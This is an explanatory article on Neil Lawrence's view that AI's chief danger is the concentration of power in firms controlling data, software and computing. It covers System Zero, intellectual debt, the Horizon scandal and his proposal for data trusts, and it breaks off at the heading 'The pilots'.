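# Neil Lawrence on AI, Concentrated Power and the Digital Oligarchy

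## Neil Lawrence's career and the origins of the argument

Neil Lawrence is a computer scientist and the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at the University of Cambridge. Since 2015 he has argued that the main danger of artificial intelligence (AI) is the power it gives to the few companies that control data and software. He calls rule by these companies a digital oligarchy, and he thinks fear of a rogue superintelligence distracts from it.

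Lawrence first published the argument in the Guardian on 5 March 2015, when he was a professor at Sheffield. About a week later he posted a longer text, *Beware the Rise of the Digital Oligarchy*, on his own site. In it he worried less about the machines than about "the humans with enhanced powers of data access" (Lawrence, 2015). He has since worked for Amazon, taken a chair that DeepMind paid for and co-founded a company. That career gave him some of his evidence, and it also gives readers a reason to ask about his interests.

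### The basic terms

Machine learning is the technique behind most of what people now call AI. In an ordinary program, a programmer writes the rules. In machine learning, the programmer sets up a general formula with many adjustable numbers, supplies examples, and has the computer alter the numbers until the formula's outputs match the examples. The computer then applies the formula to new cases. In *Skin in the game*, a podcast interview that the investment firm Hg released at the end of 2025, Lawrence says that an early use of machine learning at Facebook was to suggest people a user might know, and that these suggestions helped the network grow quickly. Data matters so much to his argument because a company with more examples of how people behave can generally predict their behaviour better.

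In data protection law, a shopper who uses a supermarket loyalty card is a data subject, the person the data describes. The supermarket is the data controller, the organisation that decides how to use the data.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can do, though definitions vary. *The artificial key to a better tomorrow* (Çıtak, 2024) takes it to mean machines that reach human-level intelligence. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all such work. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1964, in a passage that *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) quotes at length. Good reasoned that because designing machines is itself intellectual work, a machine that beat people at all such work could design a still better one, and the process would leave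 human intelligence far behind. Lawrence rejects this kind of reasoning, which people who fear losing control of AI often start from.

### From engineering to care.data

Lawrence first trained as a mechanical engineer, at the University of Southampton according to the encyclopedia entry *Neil Lawrence*. He was working on an oil rig when he read about neural networks, a family of machine-learning programs loosely modelled on brain cells, and he went back to university to study them. In 2000 he finished a PhD at Cambridge on approximating probabilities that are too laborious to calculate exactly. He then worked at Microsoft Research, Sheffield and Manchester. He returned to Sheffield in August 2010. *Professor Neil Lawrence*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, records that he held a chair there across neuroscience and computer science.

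Lawrence told Hg that at Microsoft, a new feature had to be on a list two years before the product's release. Less than ten years later, he visited a colleague at Facebook, which then had almost a billion users, and found that trusted engineers could change nearly any code and see it go live within the week. He calls the reach of such changes their "blast radius". He thinks even a well-meaning company of that size cannot foresee all the consequences of what it releases.

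Lawrence names care.data, a public project, as the turning point. NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, launched the scheme in 2013 to copy patients' records from family doctors' computers into a central database and link them with other health and social care data. Researchers were among the intended users. Extraction was due to begin in 2014, but the organisers suspended the scheme that year, and the government scrapped it in July 2016. In *Care.data and access to UK health records*, Presser, Hruskova and colleagues attribute its problems to mismanagement, poor communication, weak protection of patients' anonymity, and conflict with doctors. They conclude that such a scheme needs consent rules that are easy to understand and strong oversight of anyone who buys the data.

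Lawrence had seen an enormous opportunity for health in the plan, but he was shaken to find that the people in charge had not thought deeply about the possibilities or the risks. He had assumed they understood both. He began to discuss digital rights with a friend, a barrister at Doughty Street Chambers who had worked on digital law, and from there moved into philosophy and the social side of putting technology to use. He finished the book about ten years after these first worries.

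Care.data is a slightly odd origin for a thesis about corporate power, because the state ran it and the lesson Lawrence drew was about competence. He reports that people with authority over a great deal of data did not understand what they were doing with it. He had to argue separately, in the essays, that private companies were gathering too much of that authority.

### Amazon, Cambridge and *The Atomic Human*

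Lawrence joined Amazon in 2016, after the first essays, and spent three years as a director of machine learning at its Cambridge office. Hachette Book Group's author biography, *Neil Lawrence*, lists work on the Alexa voice assistant, the Prime Air drone service and the supply chain. By his account, Amazon had learned to put machine-learning components into its software but had no settled practice for monitoring them afterwards. A component that improves results today may make them worse in six months, and nobody will know unless someone measures its effect. His group spent much of its time teaching other teams to take these measurements.

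He also admired Amazon's retail business, where, he says, staff traced even a single failed order to its cause, because a complaint that contradicted the statistics meant that something was wrong. He thinks Amazon is losing this habit and blames its cloud division, where the customer is often a finance or technology chief who buys the service without ever using it. He criticizes technology companies more generally for becoming efficient by moving away from the people their systems affect.

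He took up the Cambridge chair on 1 October 2019. He is also the academic lead of ai@cam, the university's AI initiative, according to *Interview Neil Lawrence*, which the German innovation agency SPRIND published in May 2026. Its work includes public dialogues on AI in local government and training for researchers. ai@cam's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) counts four companies that grew out of research the initiative had supported.

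*The Atomic Human*, his book for general readers, came out in 2024. The title draws on the Greek idea of the atom as a piece that cannot be cut any further. Lawrence imagines machines slicing away one human ability after another and asks what remains. His answer is vulnerability. People communicate slowly, live briefly and can lose their reputations, so it means something when a person stands behind a decision. A machine has none of this at stake, and nobody can hold it to account in the same way. Lawrence gives the example of a coding assistant that kept listing "AI Assistants" as the author of its plans. He objected because he would have to answer for the plans, even though the tool had written most of the lines.

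This point also connects the book to the argument about power. If only people can answer for what a machine does, a company that deploys one cannot pass the responsibility to it. According to the publisher's summary, which Futures Podcast reproduces in *Why Machines Can’t Replace Us w/ Neil Lawrence* (2024), the book shows readers "how to counteract the digital oligarchy".

### Advice to government

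Lawrence also had a formal advisory role in British policy for four years. The UK government's *Leading experts appointed to AI Council*, a press release of 16 May 2019, lists him among the first members of an independent committee that advised ministers on AI. He was still at Amazon when he was appointed. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Chris Bishop of Microsoft, who had supervised Lawrence's doctorate, joined at the same time. Members sat as individuals and did not formally represent their employers. The council ended in July 2023. According to the UK government's *AI Council* (2023), members' terms were running out and a wider group of advisers would take over, alongside a new taskforce working on AI safety.

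The second post was at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body that helped organisations use data and AI in ways the public could trust. Lawrence sat on its advisory board from 2021 to 2023. The UK government's *Advisory Board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* lists him as interim chair by April 2022, and the board closed on 9 September 2023. Earlier that year, Lawrence had used both titles to sign a letter warning the Secretary of State against "simplistic narratives around existential threats". On leaving, he praised the centre for turning a wide range of expert advice into workable policy, as quoted in the CDEI's *Championing responsible innovation* (2023).

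Lawrence spent these years inside the institutions he wanted to strengthen, alongside people from companies whose power worried him.

### Interests

Lawrence has been open about his commercial ties, four of which are relevant here. The CDEI's 2022 register also lists two smaller ones, an advisory role at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline and his own consulting company.

In 2015 he advised CitizenMe, a London start-up, and disclosed this at the end of the longer essay. Of all his interests, this one is closest to the argument, because the essay called for better models of data ownership and CitizenMe sold a way for people to see and trade their own data. CitizenMe's *Daily Telegraph Interview* describes a plan for subscribers to pay a few pounds a month, or use the service free and give the company a 10 per cent cut when they sold data. The University of Cambridge Psychometrics Centre's *Innovate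 UK* describes a publicly funded project on which CitizenMe worked with the Sheffield institute that housed Lawrence's research group. One aim was an algorithm that would draw "deep psychological and emotional insights" from people's texts. The essay had warned about such detailed profiles, although CitizenMe meant to give them to the users themselves. The app reached about half a million monthly users before it closed, and Daily Research News Online's *Evolution for CitizenMe's On-Device Behavioural Tech* (2026) reports that its team now supplies technology to market-research panels.

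Lawrence's second tie is to Amazon, where he learned first-hand how a very large company works and perhaps developed some loyalty to it. He had published the argument before he went there, so neither gratitude nor disappointment can explain its origin.

The third is the chair, which DeepMind, owned by Google since 2014, endowed with a gift that the University of Cambridge announced in 2018. Synced's *Amazon ML Director Begins DeepMind Professorship at Cambridge* (2019) reports that DeepMind also agreed to support four Master's students from underrepresented groups. The university promised that the holder would have "full academic freedom", and an endowment is a capital sum, which gives the donor less control over a professor than a yearly grant would. ai@cam's annual report also names Google Research as one of five funders of later work on its projects. This funding does not seem to have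 made Lawrence agree with DeepMind, which often presents its results as steps towards AGI, an idea he calls "nonsense".

The fourth, Trent AI, is current. Lawrence founded it in 2025 with Eno Thereska and Zhenwen Dai and is its chief scientist. The company sells security for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Its own software agents scan a customer's systems, assess the risks and repair weaknesses. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent security startup Trent AI launches with $13M in funding* (2026) adds that the product checks the code that agents write. Tech.eu's *OpenAI and Spotify leaders back London-based AI agent security startup* (2026) reports that executives at OpenAI and Amazon Web Services took part in the $13 million funding round. Lawrence therefore gains if businesses adopt agents widely and worry about securing them. He publicly advises businesses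 to get on with deploying AI carefully and to ignore talk of AGI, which suits such a company well.

Lawrence explains AGI talk partly by what technology executives stand to gain from it, so he can hardly object to being asked about his own interests. In either case, a motive is a reason to check a claim, but the claim may still be true. Where Lawrence reasons from public facts, such as what the law allows or what a company did, readers can check for themselves and his interests hardly matter. They matter more where the evidence is his own word, as with his description of Amazon's habits and his assurance to Hg that among researchers "pretty much no one" expects a superintelligence.

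### How the emphasis moved

The target has stayed the same for more than ten years, but Lawrence has changed what he says about it.

- 2015 and 2016: personal data. The first essay compared accumulated data with the accumulated capital of a medieval bank. Open Data Incubator's *The information barons threaten our autonomy and our privacy* is a repost of a later essay from 2015, in which Lawrence set a company's legal duty to its data subjects beside a medieval lord's duty to his serfs. In the same period he gave the name System Zero to automated decision-making that uses people's data to anticipate them.
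- 2024: software and institutions. *The Atomic Human* asks who controls the systems that now carry much of society's information, and what an open and democratic society needs in order to keep them in check.
- 2025 and 2026: AGI as a commercial story. Teixeira (2025), in *Neil Lawrence, investigador de IA*, a Portuguese magazine interview, presents him as a critic of digital oligarchies who does not blame AI itself and finds existential fears baseless. By the end of that year he was telling Hg that technology chiefs promote AGI because "they're trying to protect their business". In May 2026 he complained to SPRIND that "simplistic ideas like an AI race" had talked Europe out of its confidence.

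Lawrence was sceptical about thinking machines from the start, but his reasons have changed. In 2015 he responded to calls for regulation from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking by saying that most of his colleagues thought the kind of machines the two men feared lay "beyond the horizon of current research". Ten years later he was saying that a computer could never be the same as a human intelligence, however far the technology advanced, and that those who predicted otherwise had something to sell. Progress in AI can disprove the first claim, but it bears much less on the second, which depends on what one means by intelligence and on whether a machine would need the human kind to be dangerous.

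## How control of data and software becomes power

Lawrence developed his argument about power over a decade, in essays, talks and one book. It starts with the records that companies collect and ends with the courts, professions and public bodies that should keep those companies in check.

### Accumulated data

In the 2015 essay, Lawrence recalls a colleague showing him the site of the Bank of St George in Genoa. The bank financed the emperor Charles V and governed many of Genoa's possessions on the republic's behalf. Its influence came from pooling the money of wealthy clients who trusted it. Lawrence thinks pooling data gives power in the same way. One supermarket receipt is worth almost nothing, but millions of them are valuable to a company that can link them to other records.

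Suppose a supermarket notices that a customer has stopped buying wine, which people do for any of many reasons. If the supermarket could link the receipts to the customer's web searches, card payments and movements, it could compare the combined record with those of thousands of other people, some of whom turned out to be pregnant, ill or short of money. A program fitted to those earlier cases could then estimate how likely each of these is for the customer, who never has to disclose anything. As evidence that this works, Lawrence has cited Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, who showed in 2013 that digital records of behaviour predict private traits.

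Psychologists and social scientists long tried to characterise people with questionnaires, which were expensive to compile and hand out. Answering one carried little risk because the answers never accumulated. In Lawrence's view, data has since become cheap to acquire, and the aim has shifted from describing groups to understanding each person. People also give away information about others. Lawrence points out that if he and his wife shared their genetic data, they would also reveal part of their children's genomes.

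Lawrence stresses that the comparison with the bank fails when people want to withdraw their data. Christopher Columbus sent the bank instructions for his money, and the bank held it only on his terms. In 2015 Lawrence complained that people could leave an online service, and in Europe could ask to see their records, but could not remove them. Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right to demand erasure in many circumstances. In a 2023 lecture at Oxford, Lawrence accepted that people have rights over their data but doubted that one person could use them. He said that if he rang Google to ask it to stop doing something with his data, nobody would take the call. He therefore favours bodies such as data trusts, which would exercise many people's rights together.

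Even a right that worked perfectly would not restore Columbus's position. A bank that pays out a deposit no longer has the money, but a company that deletes a record may already have used it to train a model. The company can also still make good guesses about the person who left, using the records of similar people who stayed.

Later in 2015 Lawrence put the conclusion more bluntly, in an article that Open Data Incubator reposted: "The data controllers become people controllers." He counted governments as well as companies among the "data barons". His examples were two companies that had lost control of data. Carphone Warehouse said that attackers might have reached the details of up to 2.4 million customers, and TalkTalk at first feared a breach affecting four million. These cases show carelessness, and that customers usually learn of it too late, but they don't show anyone controlling people.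 To control people, a company that can predict their behaviour also needs some way to act on the prediction.

### The speed gap

Lawrence uses arithmetic to explain why people are so exposed to machines that hold their data. He measures information in bits, a unit defined by the American engineer Claude Shannon. One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. In *The Atomic Human*, Lawrence (2024) explains that Shannon estimated an average English word carries about 12 bits. People speak 100 to 200 words a minute, or 1,200 to 2,400 bits, which Lawrence rounds to 2,000. In his slides for a talk in Bedford in July 2026, he puts machines at 600 billion bits a minute. That is 300 million times the rate for speech, a ratio he also quoted to Hg.

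The book has a ratio of 30 million because Lawrence puts the machine's rate there at 60 billion bits a minute. He explained at Oxford that a connection of one gigabit (a billion bits) per second carries that much in a minute. The higher figure, which needs a connection ten times as fast, already appears in his slides for *The Atomic Human* from a September 2024 talk to Cambridge alumni. In an earlier version of the comparison, in the commentary *Living Together*, Lawrence (2017) puts a person's rate at about 100 bits a second.

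| Where the figures appear | Person, bits a minute | Machine, bits a minute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Living Together* (table of rough values) | 6,000 | 60 billion | 10 million |
| Oxford lecture and *The Atomic Human* (book) | 2,000 | 60 billion | 30 million |
| Slides from 2024 and 2026 | 2,000 | 600 billion | 300 million |

The argument holds whichever row is right. Even at a ratio of ten million to one, a machine can receive in a second what a person would need months to say.

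The embodiment factor adds computing to the comparison. Lawrence defines it as

embodiment factor = computing power ÷ communication bandwidth

In 2017 Lawrence took a desktop computer that performs about 10 billion calculations a second and sends about a billion bits a second. Dividing the first number by the second gives a factor of 10. For a person, he used an estimate of the computation needed to simulate a brain, about a billion billion calculations a second. Dividing that by the 100 bits a second a person can communicate gives 10<sup>16</sup>, or ten thousand trillion. People can therefore pass on almost none of their thinking. Lawrence compares the human mind to a Formula One engine on bicycle wheels, and the computer to a go-kart.

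In talks, Lawrence converts the factor into the time needed to communicate one second's worth of computation: about 20 minutes for a computer and 5 billion years for a person. These figures illustrate an enormous gap but are too rough to treat as measurements. At one bit per calculation, the human figure comes to roughly one billion years, not five. The computer's 20 minutes also stayed the same when Lawrence raised its communication rate tenfold, which should have cut the time to two minutes. The brain estimate is itself a guess about how much computation a simulation would need.

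In the book, Lawrence connects the gap to power through privacy. People partly control who they are by choosing what to reveal, and because they communicate so slowly, they could once reveal only a little. He cites the law professor Arthur Miller, who warned in 1971 that a reel of tape less than 5,000 feet long could hold a twenty-page dossier on every American. A machine can now read far longer dossiers in moments, while the people described cannot see what the company knows about them or how it uses that information.

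The speed gap, however, is between people and machines, while the argument is about inequality between companies and everybody else. Anyone with a laptop and a good connection has a machine about as fast as the one in Lawrence's table, but they don't have the records of a billion other people or control of the software those people use every day. The speed gap explains why holding a lot of data is so useful, but the inequality comes from who holds it.

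### Steering what people see

System Zero is Lawrence's account of how companies act on their predictions. The name extends a distinction, popularised by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Lawrence places System Zero underneath both. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas programme, quotes a passage from the book in which he adds that System Zero prejudges what people want and narrows what they see.

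A news feed is the simplest case. The company sets a measurable goal, such as clicks or time spent. The program shows a reader some articles and records which ones the reader opens. It does the same with millions of other people and learns which material works best on readers with a similar history. It then uses this to choose what to show next, so a reader who tends to click on stories that confirm an existing opinion sees more of them. This can happen without anyone at the company planning it or knowing what the opinion is.

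*Living Together* argues that System Zero already serves people's goals, but mainly their impulsive ones. A reader may want to understand the other side of an argument and still click on an article that mocks it, and the program records only the click. Lawrence wrote that such a system gives people what they want but not what they aspire to, and that it does so without their noticing, so they don't object.

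Companies compete for human attention, which is limited. Lawrence told Hg that the number of people will not grow much and that each has only so many hours. He compared attention to gold in an economy that runs on it, and said companies will keep trying to corner the supply. This competition is close to zero-sum, because time people spend on one feed is time they can't spend on a newspaper, a rival service or a conversation.

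Lawrence's *Living Together* is a commentary and reports no experiments on how far a feed changes people's beliefs. The stronger claim, that System Zero limits people's freedom of action, therefore needs evidence from elsewhere. An argument about power doesn't depend on that claim, because a company that decides which of ten thousand articles a person sees first has power over publishers, advertisers and political campaigns even if readers never change their minds.

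### Systems that nobody understands

Lawrence thinks the companies do not know exactly what they are doing, and he borrows the term intellectual debt to explain why. The Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain uses it for what builds up when people accept answers that work without finding out why they work. His example in *Intellectual Debt* is modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake by a mechanism its leaflet lists as unknown. In an earlier article with the same title, he compared machine learning to a Magic 8-Ball (a fortune-telling toy) that somehow keeps being right.

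Lawrence (2020), in *Intellectual Debt and the Death of the Programmer*, broadens the term "intellectual debt" by comparing it with technical debt. Programmers incur technical debt when they rush out a system without thinking about how to maintain it, and intellectual debt when they do so without thinking about how to explain it. By this definition, even a system made entirely of ordinary, readable code can carry intellectual debt if it is big enough.

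The cause is a sensible working method called separation of concerns. No one can hold a very large program in mind, so managers divide it into parts and give each to a small team. Suppose one team writes the software for a shop's till, another the network link and a third the central accounts. If the connection drops and the till sends a payment twice, the accounts will show a debt that does not exist, even though each part may have done exactly what its team intended. Checking the parts separately will not find this error. *Auto AI and Machine Learning Systems Design*, on Lawrence's website, likewise says that a machine learning system can be unfair or impossible to explain even when every model in it passes the tests.

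Lawrence's main British example is Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. It showed shortfalls in the accounts of local branches, and the Post Office pursued the sub-postmasters who ran them, many through the criminal courts. Green (2021), in *Computer says ‘guilty’*, quotes the barrister Paul Marshall as saying that in almost all the cases a Horizon shortfall was the only evidence against the defendant. English courts also presumed that computer evidence was reliable. According to *Seeing beyond the Post Office Horizon*, this presumption made it harder for defendants to obtain disclosure. Moorhead (2024), in *The Hamlyn Lectures*, puts the number of cases in the hundreds, and arguably the thousands.

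In *The Open Society and its AI*, Lawrence (2024) describes Horizon as a system that neither the Post Office nor Fujitsu could control. In a later account, Green, a legal commentator, argues that the Post Office's executives, lawyers and investigators knew or should have known that the system was flawed, and that some of them then tried to cover up what had happened. If Green is right, ignorance caused less of the harm than Lawrence suggests. The sub-postmasters suffered because the other side had the records, the experts and the money, and could insist that the computer was right. The case involved no AI and no Silicon Valley company, and it supports Lawrence's argument about information asymmetry better than his argument about intellectual debt.

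Facebook, whose weekly releases struck Lawrence on his visit, is a larger example. After the 2016 US election, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, dismissed the suggestion that Facebook had helped Donald Trump win as a "crazy idea". According to Ethics Unwrapped, the company's own eleven-month investigation then found that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian government operation, had used the site to reach 126 million Americans. Reaching people does not mean changing their votes, but Facebook had not known what outsiders were doing with its own system. AI agents may make this worse. The course notes *Intellectual Debt in the Agent Era* warn that agents act faster than anyone can review their actions.

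This part of the argument is in some tension with System Zero, because a company that cannot foresee what its software will do seems an unlikely oligarch. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as the ability to secure outcomes one favours, even when others resist. By that definition, Facebook had plenty of power over engagement, which it measured, and much less over the political effects. Lawrence worries about both the power and the lack of control. A company can choose its goal, profit from it and leave everyone else to deal with the unintended consequences.

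### What happens to the institutions

In *The Open Society and its AI*, Lawrence moves from how individuals are harmed to how democracy is harmed. He draws on Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice who enchants a broom to do his chores and cannot stop it until his master comes home and ends the spell. Lawrence asks who the master would be in real life and takes his answer from the philosopher Karl Popper.

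Popper decided to write *The Open Society and Its Enemies* in March 1938, on the day the Nazis invaded his native Austria. He distrusted grand designs for society, even those of the most admired thinkers. As Lawrence summarizes the worry in *AI needs to serve people, science, and society*, the ideas of "great men" become totalitarian when imposed on a society. Popper trusted lawyers, accountants, civil servants and other "piecemeal social engineers", who work through institutions, try limited reforms and correct them when they fail.

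Lawrence argues that software has taken away the tools of these professions. Computers have replaced the books, letters and ledgers that professionals could read and check for themselves, and software engineers decide how the replacements work. Engineers at the big technology companies have the most power over this. An accountant can audit a ledger but may be unable to audit the program that produced it. In Lawrence's version of the story, the apprentice has robbed the master of his powers. He reads Zuckerberg's 2019 call for regulation of social media as an apprentice's cry for help. He casts OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as the latest apprentices, because they hope to solve society's problems with a general intelligence that OpenAI itself would develop and control.

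Lawrence calls the result "information totalitarianism", meaning that a few companies decide how information moves through a society and the institutions that should question them have lost the means to do so. It involves no dictator or secret police. In 2025 he told Teixeira that the East India Company was a historical parallel. The company and the British government were separate bodies with complicated ties, and he said their history shows why companies should not run countries.

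Lawrence's diagnosis fits Horizon well, since judges and lawyers treated a printout as proof, but "totalitarianism" is too strong a word for democracies in general. Popper was writing about regimes that had abolished independent courts, whereas American courts have found that Google holds an illegal monopoly in search. Lawrence also doesn't measure how much weaker the professions have become. He does show, with examples, how software can weaken an institution, and that narrower claim is easier to defend.

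### Data, chips and money in 2026

Lawrence worked out most of this when the companies causing concern ran social networks, search engines and shops. People now measure concentration in hardware. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

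Building on this scale takes a lot of money. Teixeira told Lawrence in March 2025 that the five big technology companies would invest $320 billion in AI that year.

These figures fit poorly with a theory that starts with personal data. Nvidia and TSMC have the largest shares on the list and hold very little data about the public. OpenAI and Anthropic began without the personal records that a search engine or social network collects. They trained their models largely on text from the internet and got computing capacity by taking money from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. For anyone who wants to build a leading model, chips and capital now seem to matter more than personal data. In 2015 Lawrence treated the Bank of St George as an example of an old kind of power, beside which a new kind was emerging, but the old kind is still strong.

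Personal data still helps a company decide what to show people and sell them, which is what System Zero describes. It also helped pay for the data centres, because Google and Meta earned much of their money from targeted advertising. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in *Artificial Power* (2025) that the big firms became dominant by amassing data, computing infrastructure and money together, and that this combination let them edge out or buy competitors. Lawrence's position has shifted in the same direction. He told Teixeira that the companies built their power with digital systems that had no AI in them, and he called the investment boom a form of bubble.

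Some evidence points away from concentration. The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling steeply, so a capability that only a rich laboratory can offer one year may be cheap soon afterwards. Chinese developers also publish strong models with open weights, so anyone can download the numbers that training produced and run the model on their own machines. American companies, including large ones, have started using these models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. A real oligarchy should be able to stop its customers from leaving like this. The AI Now Institute, though alarmed by the industry's power, also considers that power inflated and open to disruption.

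Cheap models mostly weaken the companies that sell models, though. Even a free model has to run on chips, which many businesses rent from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and those companies gain from the extra demand whichever model people use. Stead and Hobbs allow that a developer could make its systems widely available and still capture almost all the economic benefit because of how the market works. A start-up could use a free model to build a better news feed than Facebook's, but it would still have none of Facebook's users and no record of what they like to read.

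## Lawrence's remedies and what has come of them

Lawrence's best-known remedy is the data trust, a legal body whose trustees manage people's pooled data and must act in those people's interests. He proposed it in a June 2016 Guardian op-ed, *Data trusts could allay our privacy fears*, and at the time he expected such bodies to prevent a digital oligarchy. His later remedies rely more on professions, regulators and European industry.

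### How a data trust would work

An ordinary trust separates control of an asset from its benefits. A grandmother might transfer her savings to a solicitor, who then legally holds the money but must use it for her grandchildren. The grandmother is the trustor (English lawyers usually say settlor), the solicitor is the trustee and the grandchildren are the beneficiaries. In a data trust, the trustors and beneficiaries are mostly the same people, the data subjects, and they appoint an independent trustee to act for them.

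Lawrence worked out the legal detail with Sylvie Delacroix, a law professor. In their scheme, people hand their data rights to a trustee, and the data itself can stay where it is. *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019) concentrates on three GDPR rights: erasure, access, which lets people see what a company holds about them, and portability, which lets them take some of it elsewhere in a form that other computers can read. Hardly anyone uses these rights. The paper cites research in which some large organisations reported that they had never received an access request, although the right was more than fifteen years old. A trustee could make requests for all the members at once. The GDPR gives a company a month to answer, but Delacroix and Lawrence think trusts would need direct links between computers that answer in milliseconds.

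Trustees owe the members undivided loyalty, a much stricter standard than the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. They may charge for their work, but they may not profit from the trust or let their own interests conflict with the members'. If members sue, the trustees have to show that they acted properly, and a court can enforce the trust. Delacroix and Lawrence therefore reject a rival proposal by the American law professor Jack Balkin to place such duties on the technology companies themselves. A company that earns money for its shareholders from its users' data cannot also be loyal only to the users, any more than a doctor can prescribe a drug impartially while holding shares in its manufacturer.

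The trustee's bargaining power is supposed to come from portability and erasure together. If a company offers good terms, the trustee supplies every member's data, and if the company then misuses the data, the trustee withdraws all of it. Members can also move to another trust, so trustees who bargain badly lose members and influence. *Data Trusts* (Ruhaak, 2019) compares the arrangement to a trade union. One passenger who deletes the Uber app in protest changes nothing, but a trustee who threatens to cut off many passengers' data may get a response from the company.

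Lawrence compares data trusts to the land societies of Victorian Britain. By his account, the Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to men who owned freehold land, which most men could not afford. Land societies pooled their members' money, bought large tracts and divided them into plots, each of which brought its owner a vote. The comparison illustrates pooling well, but the law guaranteed a vote to a man once he had his plot, whereas nothing guarantees that the members of a data trust will be heard.

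### A medical trust and the Royal Free deal

The op-ed responded to a deal under which the Royal Free, a London hospital group, shared up to 1.6 million patients' records with DeepMind. The company was developing Streams, an app that warned doctors when a patient's kidneys might be failing. The Royal Free said the app was part of patients' direct care, so it could rely on implied consent and did not have to tell each of them. Lawrence asked who was acting for the patients, since the company had profits to consider and clinicians had research careers. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, ruled that the Royal Free had broken data protection law. Lawrence criticised the deal three years before he took the chair that DeepMind endowed.

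Suppose instead that 200,000 people with kidney disease had already formed a trust. Its founding document allows research into their illness, forbids marketing and requires researchers to publish their results. When a company asks for complete medical records, the trustees offer kidney test results and the relevant parts of each history, which the company may analyse only on a secure system that the trustees can inspect. The company has a reason to accept, because the members have agreed in advance and it does not have to recruit them one by one. If it breaks the terms, the trustees end its access and demand that it erase the data. A member who dislikes the deal can move to a stricter trust.

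Delacroix and Lawrence also think trusts would let patients decide about consent in calmer circumstances, by choosing a trust while they are well. At present, doctors and researchers often ask for consent study by study, sometimes when a person is waiting for news of a serious diagnosis.

The example also shows how much depends on the law. Under the GDPR, researchers can refuse an erasure request that would seriously impair their work, so the trustees' main threat might fail when they needed it. The hospital also already had the records, and if it could lawfully share them for direct care without asking anyone, DeepMind would have had no reason to approach the trust.

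### Why many trusts, and why not ownership

Lawrence has changed his mind about data ownership. In 2016 he thought a trust would respect "a form of data ownership rights". Three years later, he and Delacroix argued that owning data would not give people the control they want. They borrow a comparison with a river, which several landowners may use but none may spoil for those downstream. Personal data can likewise involve several people, since a photograph can show two people and a genome describes a whole family. Owners would also have to track what hundreds of companies do with their data, and few people have the time or knowledge for that. Delacroix and Lawrence worry most that strangers can learn so much about a person's past that the person loses some say over who to become, a harm that money does not make up for.

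Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence want many data trusts because people disagree about risk. One trust might give data freely to medical research, another might seek the highest payment, and a third might release as little as possible. Competition between them would show which terms people prefer. For this to work, trusts must be easy to set up, the data must be secure, and members must be able to move and erase it.

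Delacroix and Lawrence don't fully resolve the tension between the number of trusts and their size. A trust needs a great many members before a large company will take it seriously, and every additional trust divides the membership further. They expect the trust whose terms suit the most people to grow and gain influence, but if one or two trusts end up with nearly everybody, people will have less of the choice that justified having many trusts.

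### Can a trust make a company negotiate?

Lawyers disagree about whether a trust can hold data. A 2019 legal report for the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, concluded that it cannot, because data is not property in the sense that trust law requires. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that trusts hold rights. When a solicitor keeps a client's money in a bank account, the solicitor holds a right to be paid by the bank, and nobody doubts that a trust can hold that right.

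That answers the objection about property, at least in England, but it leads to another problem. Delacroix and Lawrence accept that the GDPR does not let people assign their rights of access, portability and erasure to a trustee. It lets certain non-profit bodies bring complaints and court cases for them, but Parliament or another legislature would have to add the rest. A workshop report by the Data Trusts Initiative (2021), the Cambridge programme that later funded pilots, likewise found that a trust is possible only where people have data rights that it can hold, and that these rights differ by country. Marinotti, in *Data types data doubts data trusts*, argues that American trust law does not allow general data trusts. If they need new legislation, he adds, people should compare them with other reforms that need it. The need for legislation is a serious difficulty for Lawrence, who liked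 trusts partly because they adapted existing law and so avoided the long wait for new rules.

Even a trustee who holds the rights may have little leverage over a company. A company can refuse to erase data if it has an overriding legitimate interest in keeping it, and portability covers only data that people provided under a contract or by consent. For example, portability does not apply to credit reference agencies and erasure rarely does, so Delacroix and Lawrence suggest that trusts could press the agencies for information and for a say in how they write their terms. Those concessions would be useful, but an agency could refuse them and continue as before.

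The comparison with a trade union fails at the same point. A strike stops the work. A data trust can withdraw its members' past records, but Uber will keep collecting new ones if they still need it to get to work. Many countries also require employers to deal with a recognised union. A consultation response by the Data Trusts Initiative (2021) describes trustees winning better terms for people who now must accept a service's conditions or go without it. The service could still give the trustees the same choice.

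In *The Public Trust in Data*, Huq doubts that private trusts of the kind Delacroix and Lawrence propose are feasible, and argues that cities and states should create public ones instead. The public would become the legal beneficiary of, for example, location data gathered in a city. Companies would keep the data on their own computers, so that officials could not easily misuse it, but would have to follow the city's rules and perhaps pay a fee. New York has done something similar since 2019 by requiring Uber and Lyft to disclose details of their trips as a condition of operating. A public trust does not need to persuade companies to negotiate, because the law obliges them to comply. But it gives up some of what Lawrence wanted, because residents could not choose a different trust without moving house.

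Data about several people remains hard to handle under either plan. For genetic data, Delacroix and Lawrence suggest a family trust, in which one person places a genome in trust for the benefit of children and other relatives. This obliges the trustees to consider people who never signed anything. It doesn't settle what happens when relatives disagree, and Delacroix and Lawrence say they have not solved that problem.

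### The pilots

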